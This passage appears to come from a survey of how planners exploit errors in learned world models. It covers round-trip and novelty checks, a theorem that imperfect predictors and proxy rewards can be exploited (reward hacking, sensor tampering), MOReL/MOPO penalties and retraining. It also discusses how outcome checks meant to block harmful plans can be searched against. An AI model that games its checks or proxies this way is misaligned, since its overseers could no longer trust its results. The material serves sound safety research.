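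Tian and colleagues noticed a problem when the world model predicts only one state per block of five actions. An agent that moves right by 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 ends in the same place as one that moves right by 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so the states before and after the block are enough to work out the total but not the individual actions. On TwoRoom, a network trained to recover the total achieved an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect prediction. A network trained to recover the individual actions scored −0.04, no better than always guessing the average. Penalizing plans whose actions differ from that network's guesses therefore penalizes good plans too.

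Their round-trip check therefore compares only the sums. For a plan with H blocks, the mismatch is

r = (1/H) Σ<sub>t</sub> ‖g(z<sub>t</sub>, z<sub>t+1</sub>) − s(a<sub>t</sub>)‖<sup>2</sup>

Here z<sub>t</sub> and z<sub>t+1</sub> are the predicted states before and after block t, g is the small network that reads the summed action back from them, and s(a<sub>t</sub>) is the sum that the plan actually contains. The planner then ranks candidates by

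c + β (σ(c)/σ(r)) r

where c is the predicted cost and σ is the standard deviation across the candidates in that round. The ratio puts the mismatch on the same scale as the cost. With β = 1, the setting that gave the best result on Wall, the two terms vary equally from one candidate to another, so consistency counts about as much as closeness to the goal.

The check doesn't have to recognize a bad plan on its own. It only has to change the ranking. Write λ for the whole weight β σ(c)/σ(r). A working plan beats a failing one when

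λ (r<sub>failing</sub> − r<sub>working</sub>) > c<sub>working</sub> − c<sub>failing</sub>

Suppose λ is 1 and the model wrongly gives the failing plan a cost of 3 and the working plan a cost of 5. The planner picks the working plan if the failing plan's mismatch exceeds the working plan's by more than 2.

On Wall, the check raised success from 0.39 to 0.76 and cut the adversarial rate from 52 to 10 percent. It was the best remedy Tian and colleagues tried there that did not involve correcting the data.

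| Planner on Wall, final plan | Success |
|---|---|
| CEM alone | 0.39 |
| Actions limited to the training range | 0.52 |
| Search stopped early, at a round chosen on separate problems | 0.56 |
| Penalty for disagreement among five predictors | 0.61 |
| Penalty for mismatched single actions | 0.64 |
| Round-trip check | 0.76 |
| CEM alone, model fine-tuned on corrected labels | 0.82 |

The ensemble in the fourth row penalizes uncertainty in a common way, by marking down a plan when its five separately trained predictors disagree about it. It may have done less well because all five learned from the same faulty labels, though the researchers didn't test that explanation. The fifth row uses the same target as Seo and colleagues but the network that Tian and colleagues built for their own check, so it isn't a full test of *ACID*.

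Elsewhere, success rose from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube with CEM and from 0.56 to 0.94 on Wall with JEPA-WM and MPPI, but only from 0.37 to 0.41 on Reacher, where the effects of forces on the robot's joints don't simply add up over a block. The check added only 0.2 percent to planning time on Wall and 3.1 percent on Cube. But planners with a low adversarial rate did not improve significantly with it, and some did worse. On PushT with JEPA-WM, success was 0.67 without the check and 0.52 with it. Tian and colleagues recommend not using the check with such planners.

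A harder search can also make the check less effective. Doubling the number of rounds on Wall to 60 lowered success with the check from 0.76 to 0.65, which is still far better than the 0.28 for CEM alone. Success on Cube and TwoRoom hardly changed. Because the mismatch is part of the cost, the planner also searches for plans that keep it low, and some of those may be plans that the world model misjudges and the small network fails to flag.

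### Planning again after each step

All the results so far come from a robot that makes one plan and follows it to the end. In practice, most planners of this type execute only the first part of a plan, check where the robot is and plan again. Engineers call this model predictive control. A wrong forecast then does less damage because the next plan starts from a real observation.

With replanning, CEM's success rose from 0.64 to 0.70 on Cube and from 0.77 to 0.85 on TwoRoom. The round-trip check raised these further, to 0.81 and 0.87. On Wall, CEM reached 0.88 by its second plan, against 0.89 with the check. Part of that recovery comes from the standard set-up for Wall with replanning, which stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the plans start to get worse. Even so, CEM's first plan solved only 0.54 of the problems, so replanning made a large difference.

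Most published benchmarks report only whether the robot eventually succeeds, so a planner can score well even if its individual searches often end in adversarial plans. Vesessook and Yang found a related mismatch between what a planner scores and what the robot executes. The planner may choose a plan by its predicted final state, yet replan long before reaching that state. In their tests, scoring the part of the plan that the robot would carry out restored performance on PushT and TwoRoom.

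Replanning helps when the robot can still continue after a mistake. For example, an agent on the wrong side of a wall can turn around and look for the door. An outcome check is meant for mistakes that replanning can't fix, such as sending the wrong email, and the single-search results are a better guide to those cases.

### A novelty check that helped

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, report that checking predicted states for unfamiliarity does improve planning. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, on the same images as the world model. It reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as a measure of novelty. The planner, again CEM, adds this error to the cost for every predicted state along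 the way:

total cost = distance of the predicted end from the goal + w × (sum of the reconstruction errors)

In simulated tests, robot arms pushed small particles, pushed a rope, or picked up and placed a cloth. The novelty penalty reduced the material's final distance from its goal arrangement by about 7 percent for the particles (0.391 to 0.362), 27 percent for the rope (1.394 to 1.014) and 42 percent for the cloth (9.228 to 5.372).

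The evidence is weak because each figure is an average over only five scenes, and the results vary erratically with the weight w. For the cloth, the distance was 7.401 at a weight of 0.125, 5.372 at 0.25, 8.246 at 0.375 and 6.109 at 0.5. For the particles, the smallest weight gave a worse result than no penalty. The headline figures use the best of the four weights for each material, apparently chosen on the same scenes, so the true gains are probably smaller. Still, every weight tested improved the results for the rope and the cloth.

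The two studies involved different kinds of world model error, which may help explain why this result differs from the AUROC of 0.47. Jing and Boularias deliberately trained on little data, such as 100 recordings of five frames each for the cloth. Such a model may often predict states that look wrong, which a novelty score can detect. On Wall and Cube, by contrast, the bad plans that survived the search had realistic predicted endings.

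Jing and Boularias also applied the score earlier, during the search, when many candidates are still poor and their predicted states vary widely, whereas Tian and colleagues scored plans that the search had already optimized. They included the novelty method among the other scores they tried, and the best of those reached only 0.63. A weak signal can still improve a ranking if the planner uses it from the first round, as it does with the round-trip check. Adding the novelty penalty to the planner on Wall would be the simplest way to find out which difference matters, but nobody seems to have tried it.

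An outcome check has to judge finished plans, so the result of Tian and colleagues is the more relevant one for it.

### Planners that showed little exploitation

Two other studies looked for model exploitation and found little sign of it. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) built a planner that starts with five action sequences proposed by a trained policy network. The planner improves each sequence with a single gradient step, executes the first action of the best one and plans again. They compared predicted with actual returns over 30 test episodes of Acrobot Swingup, a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing itself upright, and found quite small differences. They suggest that the short prediction horizon and constant replanning explain this result, and caution that their models may be less accurate on other tasks.

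The amount of search is another likely reason. This planner runs its world model 75 times per decision, to predict five sequences of 15 steps. CEM on Wall runs its model 45,000 times per plan, to predict five states for each of 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds. This planner's five sequences also start from a policy whose behaviour the model was trained on, so one small improvement is unlikely to take them far from the training data. When Spieler and Behnke varied the settings of another version of their planner, more gradient steps or a longer horizon sometimes made it perform worse, and they name an inaccurate model as a possible cause.

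*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) tests a planner on a simulated robot that must reach goals without touching hazards. The planner starts from a sampled plan and improves it by repeatedly solving a simplified version of the problem around the current plan. The world model was learned from a fixed set of recordings, so no new experience could correct its errors. The concern was that such a precise optimizer would exploit those errors more than the sampling-based planners CEM and MPPI do.

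With plans of 10 steps, every planner's predicted return was too high by between 2.05 and 2.19, where reaching a goal earns a bonus of 1. With 30 steps, it was too high by between 2.41 and 2.56. Younger attributes the optimism to the way the model learned to value states, which leans towards the best results in the data. The comparison shows that the new planner is no worse than sampling, but it can't rule out that all the planners exploit the model to a similar degree, because it includes no plans that weren't found by searching.

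One of Younger's side results hints that a larger search may lead to more failures. On the easier task, with 128 times as many sequences per round, CEM's return stayed about the same (0.98 before and 0.94 after), but the share of episodes in which the robot touched a hazard rose from 18 to 26 percent. MPPI's return improved, though, and its failures barely changed, so the increase for CEM may be due to chance.

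Younger also provides the best evidence in these studies that a check on predicted outcomes can work. Part of the model estimates the distance to the nearest hazard, and the planners look for plans that keep it large enough. When a 10-step plan met this condition in the model, the robot touched a hazard within the next 10 steps about once in 2,000 steps, compared with about once in 30 when the plan didn't meet it. So the check remained informative even though the planners were searching for plans that pass it. But the forecast covered only 10 steps, and the robot replanned after each one.

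## A theorem on when an imperfect predictor can be exploited

Correcting one mistake in the training data removed most of the planners' failures on Wall, but model exploitation is a more general problem than defects in particular predictors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an optimizer has a rich enough set of options, almost any predictor that is wrong about the world ranks some pair of options in the wrong order. The paper also calculates how far ahead an optimizer can look before such a mistake can become large.

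### Two models that disagree about a choice

The theorem applies to a simplified world called a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in one of a finite number of states, and an agent takes one of a finite number of actions. A transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function scores each step. The predictor is also a transition model, and it may differ from the world's own.

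A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is more flexible than a plan because its actions can depend on what has happened so far. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it collects on average. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ<sup>t</sup>, where γ is between 0 and 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this is equivalent to a fixed chance of stopping after each step. If γ is 0.9, that chance is 1 in 10, and the process lasts 10 steps on average. This average length, 1/(1 − γ), is called the effective horizon.

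Suppose, for illustration, that a robot starts in the kitchen or the office with equal probability. Each room has a door to a charger. The robot can try the door once, and reaching the charger earns a reward of 1. Its policy consists of two numbers: p, the probability that it tries the door in the kitchen, and q, the probability that it tries the door in the office. The kitchen door opens 80 percent of the time and the office door 40 percent, but the predictor has these figures the wrong way round. Ignoring discounting, the values are:

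true value = 0.4p + 0.2q

predicted value = 0.2p + 0.4q

A policy with p = 0.6 and q = 0.4 has a true value of 0.32 and a predicted value of 0.28. A policy with p = 0.4 and q = 0.6 has a true value of 0.28 and a predicted value of 0.32. The predictor therefore ranks the second policy higher, although the first is better. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call two transition models exploitable if they rank some pair of available policies in opposite orders.

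A predictor can be wrong without being exploitable. If it halved the true chance for each door, its predicted value would be 0.2p + 0.1q. Every prediction would be too low, but the policies would still be ranked correctly. Two models that rank all policies alike are equivalent. If the predictor wrongly predicted that both doors would stay shut, every policy would have a predicted value of 0. Such a model is trivial. It can't be exploited because it ranks all policies equally, but that also makes it useless for choosing between them.

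### Comparing the directions in which value rises

The proof compares how small changes to a policy affect its value under each model. The robot's policies can be plotted as points with coordinates p and q. The true value rises fastest when p increases twice as much as q, and the predicted value rises fastest when q increases twice as much as p. Because these directions differ, some small step raises one value and lowers the other. For example, increasing p slightly and decreasing q by the same amount raises the true value and lowers the predicted value. The policies before and after this step form a misranked pair.

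This works at any point where the two directions differ, so it fails only if they agree everywhere. Most of the proof shows that the two models are then equivalent. Values change so regularly with a policy's probabilities that agreement in one small region of the map extends to all of it. Policies with equal value under one model form a connected set, so we can move from any of them to any other without changing that value. If the directions agree, the other model's value doesn't change along the way either. The two models therefore have the same ties, and they also agree on which policies are better.

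According to the theorem, two models are exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open subset, unless they are equivalent or one of them is trivial. If an open subset includes a policy, it also includes every policy close enough to that one. For the robot, any small square on the map contains an open subset.

The theorem also holds if the set contains only policies within some margin of the best, however small the margin, so the predictor can misrank even policies that a competent optimizer would consider. In the example, the best policy always tries the door and has a value of 0.6 under both models. The policy with p = 1 and q = 0.9 has a true value of 0.58 and a predicted value of 0.56, while the policy with p = 0.9 and q = 1 has a true value of 0.56 and a predicted value of 0.58. The theorem holds for nearly deterministic policies too, which almost always take the same action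 in a given state.

### The earlier theorem on reward hacking

The definition of exploitability adapts one by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022). *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* keeps the world fixed and compares the true reward function with a proxy that an optimizer uses in its place. The two functions are hackable if some policy scores higher than another under the true reward but lower under the proxy.

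In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, even though the two rooms are worth twice as much. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it sometimes gives two policies the same score when one is better, but it never scores the worse one higher.

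Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy is hackable on any set of policies with an open subset, with the same two exceptions. Their proof relies on a policy's value being a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. The proof doesn't carry over to changes in the transition model, because these affect how often the policy reaches each state as well, while changes in the reward affect only the weights. Bhamidipaty and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing directions among the policies themselves, and their theorem includes the earlier one as a special case.

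The two theorems correspond to the two gaps that can make an outcome check fail. If the predictor is wrong about what a plan will do, the transition model is wrong. If it correctly predicts a false sensor reading, the transition model may be perfect, but the reward is wrong because it scores the reading instead of what the sensor is supposed to measure. Skalse and colleagues treat sensor tampering as a special case of reward hacking.

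### Choosing from a finite list

Many optimizers choose from a list, like the million plans in the earlier example. A list contains no open subset, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the predictor may or may not be exploitable. Suppose the robot has three possible policies: try no doors, try only the kitchen door, or try whichever door it finds. Their true values are 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and their predicted values are 0, 0.2 and 0.6, so the predictor ranks them correctly. Adding a fourth policy, to try only the office door, makes the predictor exploitable. That policy has a true value of 0.2 and a predicted value of 0.4, so the predictor ranks it above trying only the kitchen door.

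Skalse and colleagues found that, for almost any finite list of policies and any true reward, some proxy reward ranks the policies differently from the true reward without reversing the order of any pair. For instance, the proxy may treat two policies as equal when the true reward ranks one above the other. Bhamidipaty and colleagues showed that transition models have no such general guarantee.

Their counterexample has two states and three policies. The first policy takes the rewarded action in both states, the second takes it in neither, and the third takes it in only one. The first therefore earns a reward at every step and the second never does, however the world moves between the states. The third comes in between, because the world is equally likely to start in either state. Every transition model ranks the three policies in this order, so even a very inaccurate predictor couldn't be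 exploited on them. But this also means that no harmless model with a different ranking exists here, which disproves the guarantee that one always does.

Nobody has found a simple condition that rules out exploitation on finite lists in general, but *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) gives an exact condition for safe selection. A model's top choice is always within ε of the best available candidate if and only if the model never ranks the worse of two candidates higher when their true values differ by more than ε. Checking this directly requires the true values, which aren't available when a plan is judged by its predicted outcome.

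### How far ahead is safe

Small reversals may not matter, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a weaker kind of safety. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank a pair of policies in opposite orders and the policies' values differ by more than ε under each model. The tolerance ε is in units of reward, and the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1.

How much tolerance is needed depends on δ, the worst-case error of the predictor. For each state and action, the error is the share of probability that the predictor puts on the wrong next states, and δ is the largest such error anywhere. Two models can't be ε-exploitable on any set of policies if the effective horizon is no longer than the safe horizon:

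H(ε, δ) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)<sup>2</sup> + 4ε/δ)]

| Worst-case error δ | Tolerance ε | Safe horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 32.6 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. Looking about ten times as far ahead therefore requires an error about a hundred times smaller.

A typicality check can serve as the reward in this formula. The agent gets 1 for each step in a state that resembles approved examples and 0 otherwise. If we treat discounting as a chance of stopping at each step, a policy's value is the average number of typical steps before stopping. The check is the same in the real world and in the predictor, but the states it scores may differ.

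The paper gives an example that reaches the limit exactly. It has two states, one typical and one atypical, with no way back from the atypical state. One policy always stays in the typical state, and the other has a 1 percent chance of leaving it at each step. The predictor confuses the two policies, so its worst-case error is 0.01.

With a horizon of 11, the steady policy actually spends 11 steps in the typical state. The drifting policy remains there after each step with probability 10/11 × 0.99 = 0.9, so it averages 1 + 0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + … = 10 typical steps. The predictor reverses these figures, giving 10 steps for the steady policy and 11 for the drifting one. The steady policy is therefore better by exactly 1 step in reality and worse by exactly 1 in the predictor, and at any longer horizon these gaps would exceed the tolerance. With a horizon of 100, the drifting policy averages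 only about 50 typical steps, but its predicted average is 100.

In this example, the drifting policy loses only one typical step in 11, but it has a 9 percent chance of ending up in the atypical state, which it can never leave. Anyone using an outcome check to prevent irreversible harm would want a much lower tolerance, which would make the safe horizon much shorter.

The weaker definition also misses some harmful errors. Suppose the predictor scores one policy slightly above another that is actually far better. The pair doesn't count as ε-exploitable because the predicted difference is so small, but an optimizer would still choose the worse policy. The loss is limited within the safe horizon, where every predicted value is within ε of the true one. By an argument in Lobel and Parr, the optimizer's choice there is at most 2ε worse than the best policy.

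### A reversal may be harmless or hard to find

The main theorem shows that a misranked pair exists, but the step used to find it in the proof can be as small as necessary, so the difference in value may be negligible. Two models can also disagree about many policies and still agree on the best one. In the charger example, a thorough search would find the policy that always tries the door, and the predictor's mistake would do no harm.

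Skalse and colleagues similarly warn that a hackable reward, as their theorem defines it, doesn't guarantee hacking. A reversal can involve a policy that is excellent in reality but scores badly on the proxy, and an optimizer is unlikely to come across such a policy. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change by accident. Likewise, an exploitable predictor won't necessarily be exploited.

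The size of the error is also a poor guide to the size of the loss. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared their bound with actual reversals in four small examples, each with a horizon of 10 steps and therefore a maximum value of 10. The bound allowed reversals of 5.58 to 8.79. Two examples had no reversal, and the largest reversals in the other two were 0.66 and 4.35. The example with the 4.35 reversal had a worst-case error of 0.64, compared with 0.81 in the example with the 0.66 reversal.

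Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested how well a learned model ranks policies on two simulated tasks, running and walking. With 45 trained policies per task, the model ordered about 98 percent of pairs correctly for running and about 90 percent for walking. One reason is that the model's errors cancel in a comparison when they are the same for both policies.

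They then trained ten policies per task further, using only the model. The policies' real returns fell on average, by 22.43 for running and 28.50 for walking. The model's predicted returns also fell on average, but only by 4.56 and 17.45. In the usual pattern of exploitation, the predicted score keeps improving, as it did for the planners on Wall. Here the optimizer failed to improve even the score it was optimizing, so the result is weak evidence about what a stronger optimizer would do.

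The theorem also requires a finite world that the agent observes completely. Robots move through continuous space and often have only camera images. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave continuous and partially observed worlds to future work, so their result doesn't strictly cover the planners in the previous section, though it matches what some of them did.

### Why average accuracy isn't enough

The safe horizon depends on the predictor's worst-case error, but ordinary tests measure average error. Suppose a predictor is perfect for 9,999 of 10,000 combinations of state and action and completely wrong for the last one. Its average error is 0.0001, which would give a safe horizon of 101 steps if put into the formula with a tolerance of 1. But its worst-case error is 1, so the guarantee covers only 2 steps.

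The formula is especially strict for predictors that predict a single next state. In a world without chance, each prediction is either exactly right or has an error of 1, because the formula ignores how close the predicted state is to the real one. An error of a millimetre in a robot arm's predicted position counts as much as an error of a metre. For such a predictor, a safe horizon of 2 steps is therefore a poor measure of the real danger.

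Worst-case errors are probably hard to find because they tend to occur where there is little data. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, propose that world models go wrong mostly for states and actions that are rare in their training data. Test data from the same recordings would also contain few of these. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, call exploitation "essentially unavoidable" but say that in practice it occurs mainly where the model is uncertain, which is why some planners penalize uncertain predictions.

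Even the average error can mislead us about which mistakes matter for a choice. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the error shared by all candidate plans from the error in the predicted differences between their outcomes. They tested four kinds of world model on four tasks, and the shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the error in the differences ranked the plans better than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error.

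*Not All Errors Matter (2026)* describes a simulated agent that has to choose between two goals. Noise in the model sometimes made the agent mistake which goal was active. The agent walked into a hazard in 35 of 240 runs and succeeded in 197. Failure depended on whether the mistake occurred when the agent had to choose, which the total prediction error didn't show.

Selection makes rare errors more important, as in the example with a million plans. Ma and Zhao prove that a model can have an R² arbitrarily close to 1 and still choose the worst candidate.

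They therefore recommend testing the candidates that the model selects. The tester repeatedly draws a new pool of candidates, lets the model choose a winner and measures only the winner's true value. If about 300 winners in a row turn out well, the tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 winners fail. With pools of 1,000, a tester who measured randomly chosen candidates instead would need about 300,000 tests without a bad overestimate to be equally confident.

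Ma and Zhao tried a version of this test on 432 trained models, using design tasks for which they knew every true value. With 120 rounds of testing, its results had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with how well the models' choices turned out. For R², the correlation was as low as 0.33.

The test is valid only for the model and kind of search it was run on. Retraining the model or searching a larger pool requires a new test. The test also requires carrying out the winning plans, so it can't be part of an outcome check on plans whose consequences would be permanent.

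## Methods that penalise or retrain an unreliable predictor

Researchers who train robots from recordings were dealing with model exploitation years before anyone proved how general it is. They mostly either keep the optimizer away from plans that the predictor may misjudge, by cutting predicted runs short or lowering their scores, or correct the predictor, usually by carrying out plans it misjudged and training it on the results. Both approaches have worked in simulation, but avoiding doubtful plans also rules out some good ones, and correcting the predictor usually requires carrying out plans that fail.

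### Measuring doubt by disagreement

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, without trying out actions in the real environment. This suits fields such as healthcare, where a bad experiment could hurt someone. But recordings never cover every situation, so a world model trained on them has to extrapolate to the ones they leave out. A policy trained inside that model can come to rely on predictions that are too favourable.

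Ideally, the planner would know how wrong the model is at each point. As *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, nobody can calculate this, because it would require the real transition probabilities. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, estimated it by training four models on the same recordings. The models differ only in their random starting weights and in the order in which they see the data. Where recordings are plentiful, all four should learn much the same thing. Where recordings are sparse, each model fills the gap in its own way, so their predictions tend to differ. The measure of disagreement is

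disc(s, a) = max<sub>i,j</sub> ‖f<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − f<sub>j</sub>(s, a)‖

Here f<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the next state that model i predicts after action a in state s, so the formula gives the distance between the two predictions that are furthest apart. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the imagined run jumps to a state called HALT, which it can never leave and where every step earns a reward of −κ, a large loss. Otherwise, the run continues normally.

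In the same year, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, let the run continue but subtracted a penalty from each reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here r is the ordinary reward, u is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. A policy can therefore take a few risky steps and return to familiar states if the rewards outweigh the penalties, whereas it cannot leave HALT once it enters.

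In MOPO, each model predicts a range of possible next states, and u is the widest of these ranges, not the disagreement between models. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that Yu and colleagues tried only this estimate. Later versions typically use disagreement, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

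In a made-up example, a delivery robot can go through a carpeted corridor or across a polished lobby. The recordings include many trips through the corridor and few across the lobby. Four models predict how many metres the robot will move in the next second, and for simplicity each route counts as a single step.

| | Corridor | Lobby |
|---|---|---|
| Reward before any penalty | 6 | 8 |
| Predicted distances in metres | 0.98, 1.00, 1.02, 1.05 | 1.0, 1.4, 1.9, 2.3 |
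| Disagreement | 0.07 | 1.3 |
| Reward after a penalty with λ = 2 | 5.86 | 5.4 |
| Result with a HALT threshold of 0.5 | Run continues | Run ends in HALT |

The robot would cross the lobby if there were no penalty, but it takes the corridor when λ = 2. The choice changes when λ × (1.3 − 0.07) exceeds 8 − 6, so λ must be above about 1.63. At λ = 1, the lobby still scores higher, with 6.7 against 5.93 for the corridor. Choosing λ well requires knowing how much real error goes with a given amount of disagreement in the lobby, and the recordings contain little evidence about that.

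Recent papers build on both methods. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends imagined runs much as MOReL does, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a penalty like MOPO's to train policies for real robots.

### What the guarantees require

Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated bodies that had to learn to move, such as a one-legged hopper. When they ran the same training without the HALT state, the policy did well at first, but on three of the four bodies its real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement, which suggests that it had begun to exploit the model. With the HALT state, progress was nearly steady, and the predicted value never rose much above the real one.

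They also proved a theorem to this effect. If the model gets the starting states right, the predicted value of any policy, with HALT included, exceeds its true value by at most

2γR<sub>max</sub>α / (1 − γ)<sup>2</sup>

Here γ is the discount factor, R<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward per step, and α is the model's largest error outside the region that leads to HALT. The limit applies to every policy, so even a thorough search can't find an exception.

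However, the limit is useful only over short horizons. With α = 0.01, R<sub>max</sub> = 1 and an effective horizon of 10 steps, the predicted value can be too high by up to 1.8, when no policy can be worth more than 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, the limit is 198, but no policy can be worth more than 100, so the limit is almost uninformative. The safe horizon shrinks because the effect of small errors grows roughly with the square of the horizon. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists short-horizon prediction among the practical requirements for robots, alongside uncertainty estimates and continued contact with real experience.

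The theorem also assumes a detector that lets a run continue only where the error is at most α, but a threshold on disagreement doesn't guarantee this. MOPO has the same gap between theory and practice. Yu and colleagues proved that the penalised return never exceeds the real return if u never underestimates the error, but they say their implementation estimates the error with heuristics.

### Errors that all the models share

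Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that every model makes. Write each model's prediction as the true next state plus a shared error b and an individual error v<sub>i</sub>. The difference between two predictions is then

f<sub>i</sub> − f<sub>j</sub> = (truth + b + v<sub>i</sub>) − (truth + b + v<sub>j</sub>) = v<sub>i</sub> − v<sub>j</sub>

The shared error b cancels, however large it is. Training more models on the same recordings doesn't help, because they can all learn that error.

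Suppose there are now plenty of lobby recordings, all made in a winter when a mat covered the polished floor. The mat is gone, and the models have no variable for it. All four predict that the robot will move about a metre, as it does in the corridor, and their predictions differ by only 0.07. The penalty falls from 2.6 to 0.14, the lobby scores 7.86 against the corridor's 5.86, and the robot slides into a wall. The burrito model with no variable for toxins would fail in the same way.

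The five predictors trained on the faulty Wall labels may have shared an error in this way. No one seems to have directly measured how much error such ensembles share, so it's hard to know how serious the problem usually is.

Selection makes shared errors more important. A planner that is penalised when the models disagree tends to discard plans that only some of them misjudge, so the misjudged plans that survive are mostly ones that all the models get wrong. In the earlier example with a million plans, suppose an ensemble exposed 89 of the 99 bad plans that passed the check and wrongly rejected no good ones. If the other 10 scored like the rest, the optimizer would still pick a bad plan about 86 percent of the time.

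### How much familiar ground allows

An outcome check by itself restricts only where a plan ends. Adding a penalty for uncertainty also restricts how the plan gets there, since it must go through states and actions for which the model's uncertainty is low.

A method that stays close to the recordings can still find new plans by combining familiar parts. The hopper's recordings came from a partly trained policy with a value of around 1,000, and MOReL used them to learn a policy with a value of 3,642. MOPO's softer penalty allows some excursions beyond the recordings, and Yu and colleagues report that MOPO outperformed earlier methods on two tasks that differed from the one in the data.

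The result still depends heavily on the recorded data. Kidambi and colleagues ran MOReL on equally large datasets from a partly trained policy and from random movements. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the learned policies scored 6,028 with the partly trained policy's data and 2,698 with the random data. On Walker2d, a walking task, they scored 3,709 and 1,290.

A cautious method can also fail to use good data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) remarks that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the recordings include expert behaviour. On one set of hopper recordings that included an expert's, MOPO scored 23.7 and MOReL scored 108.7. On this scale, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert. Over 12 datasets, MOPO averaged 36.6 and MOReL 64.4, though MOPO did better on all four HalfCheetah datasets. These comparisons come from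 the MOReL paper, which took MOPO's scores from the original publication.

MOReL can't find the best policy if that policy soon enters a region the recordings don't cover. Kidambi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any other method that learns only from the same recordings falls nearly as far short of the best policy.

An outcome check has the best chance of working on plans that resemble its predictor's training data. The office agent leaked customer data through a series of ordinary steps, and company logs would contain thousands of similar searches, files and emails. A predictor trained on those logs might well forecast the leak, and the check could then stop it. But people want a powerful optimizer partly because it can find plans that nobody has thought of, and a penalty is most likely to exclude those plans. In Arbital's game example, the machine that can fly would stay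 on the ground even when flying was safe and much faster.

### Learning from real failures

Retraining is meant to widen the range of situations on which the predictor has been trained. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) needed it for RP1, a neural network trained to improve plans. RP1 receives a plan, the predicted cost of its final state, and the direction in which small changes to the actions would alter that cost. It revises the plan and repeats this eight times. It runs the world model only 9 times per decision, compared with 9,000 for CEM.

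RP1 learned entirely inside a world model, so it could learn to exploit that model's mistakes. Sommer and Schilling examined failed episodes on the Cube task and found that when the robot arm closed its gripper and missed the cube, the world model LeWM predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. A better search can't fix this, because the model already predicts that the missed grasp will succeed.

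They therefore ran the trained planner in the simulator for 3,600 episodes, mixed these half and half with the original expert recordings, trained the world model further on the mixture, and retrained the planner. They did the same with a second world model, PLDM. A robot that does nothing succeeds on 56 percent of the test problems, so they also report a score on which doing nothing earns 0 and solving everything earns 100.

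| World model | Success before | Success after | Hard score before | Hard score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4 | 88.6 |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6 | 84.8 |

Failures fell by about a third with LeWM and by just over half with PLDM, and false grasps became much rarer in LeWM. Sommer and Schilling ran two rounds and reported the one that did better on separate validation problems. The second round did not improve LeWM, which scored 93.00 percent after the first round and 92.75 after the second, but it raised PLDM from 83.25 to 90.33 percent. They say that retraining reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it, and that it is an open question when exploitation returns. We would expect this if each round mainly corrects the errors that the last planner found, because the retrained planner then searches a changed model that may have other errors.

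Agrawal and colleagues had less success with a similar idea called online world modelling. They plan with gradients, execute the resulting actions in the simulator, record the states these actually lead to, and train the world model on the corrected trajectories. This raised the success rate from 68 to 88 percent on PointMaze but left it unchanged on PushT and Wall. It also didn't narrow the gap between predicted and simulated costs. They conclude that missing data isn't necessarily the cause of that gap.

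The two studies may have faced different kinds of error. Predicting that a missed grasp will pick up a cube is a factual mistake, which recordings of missed grasps contradict directly. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that their planner failed because the predicted cost changed too abruptly as the actions changed, which left many false low points where the search could get stuck. New recordings didn't make the predicted cost any smoother.

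Collecting failures for retraining can also do much more harm outside a simulator. At RP1's original success rates, roughly 400 of LeWM's 3,600 episodes would have failed. For a real robot arm, 400 missed grasps would be a nuisance, but the office agent would have to leak real customer data before anyone could train its predictor on the leak. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that had no model of a pedestrian trapped underneath it and kept driving, dragging the person along. Developers could use the recording to improve the next model, but the pedestrian had already been injured.

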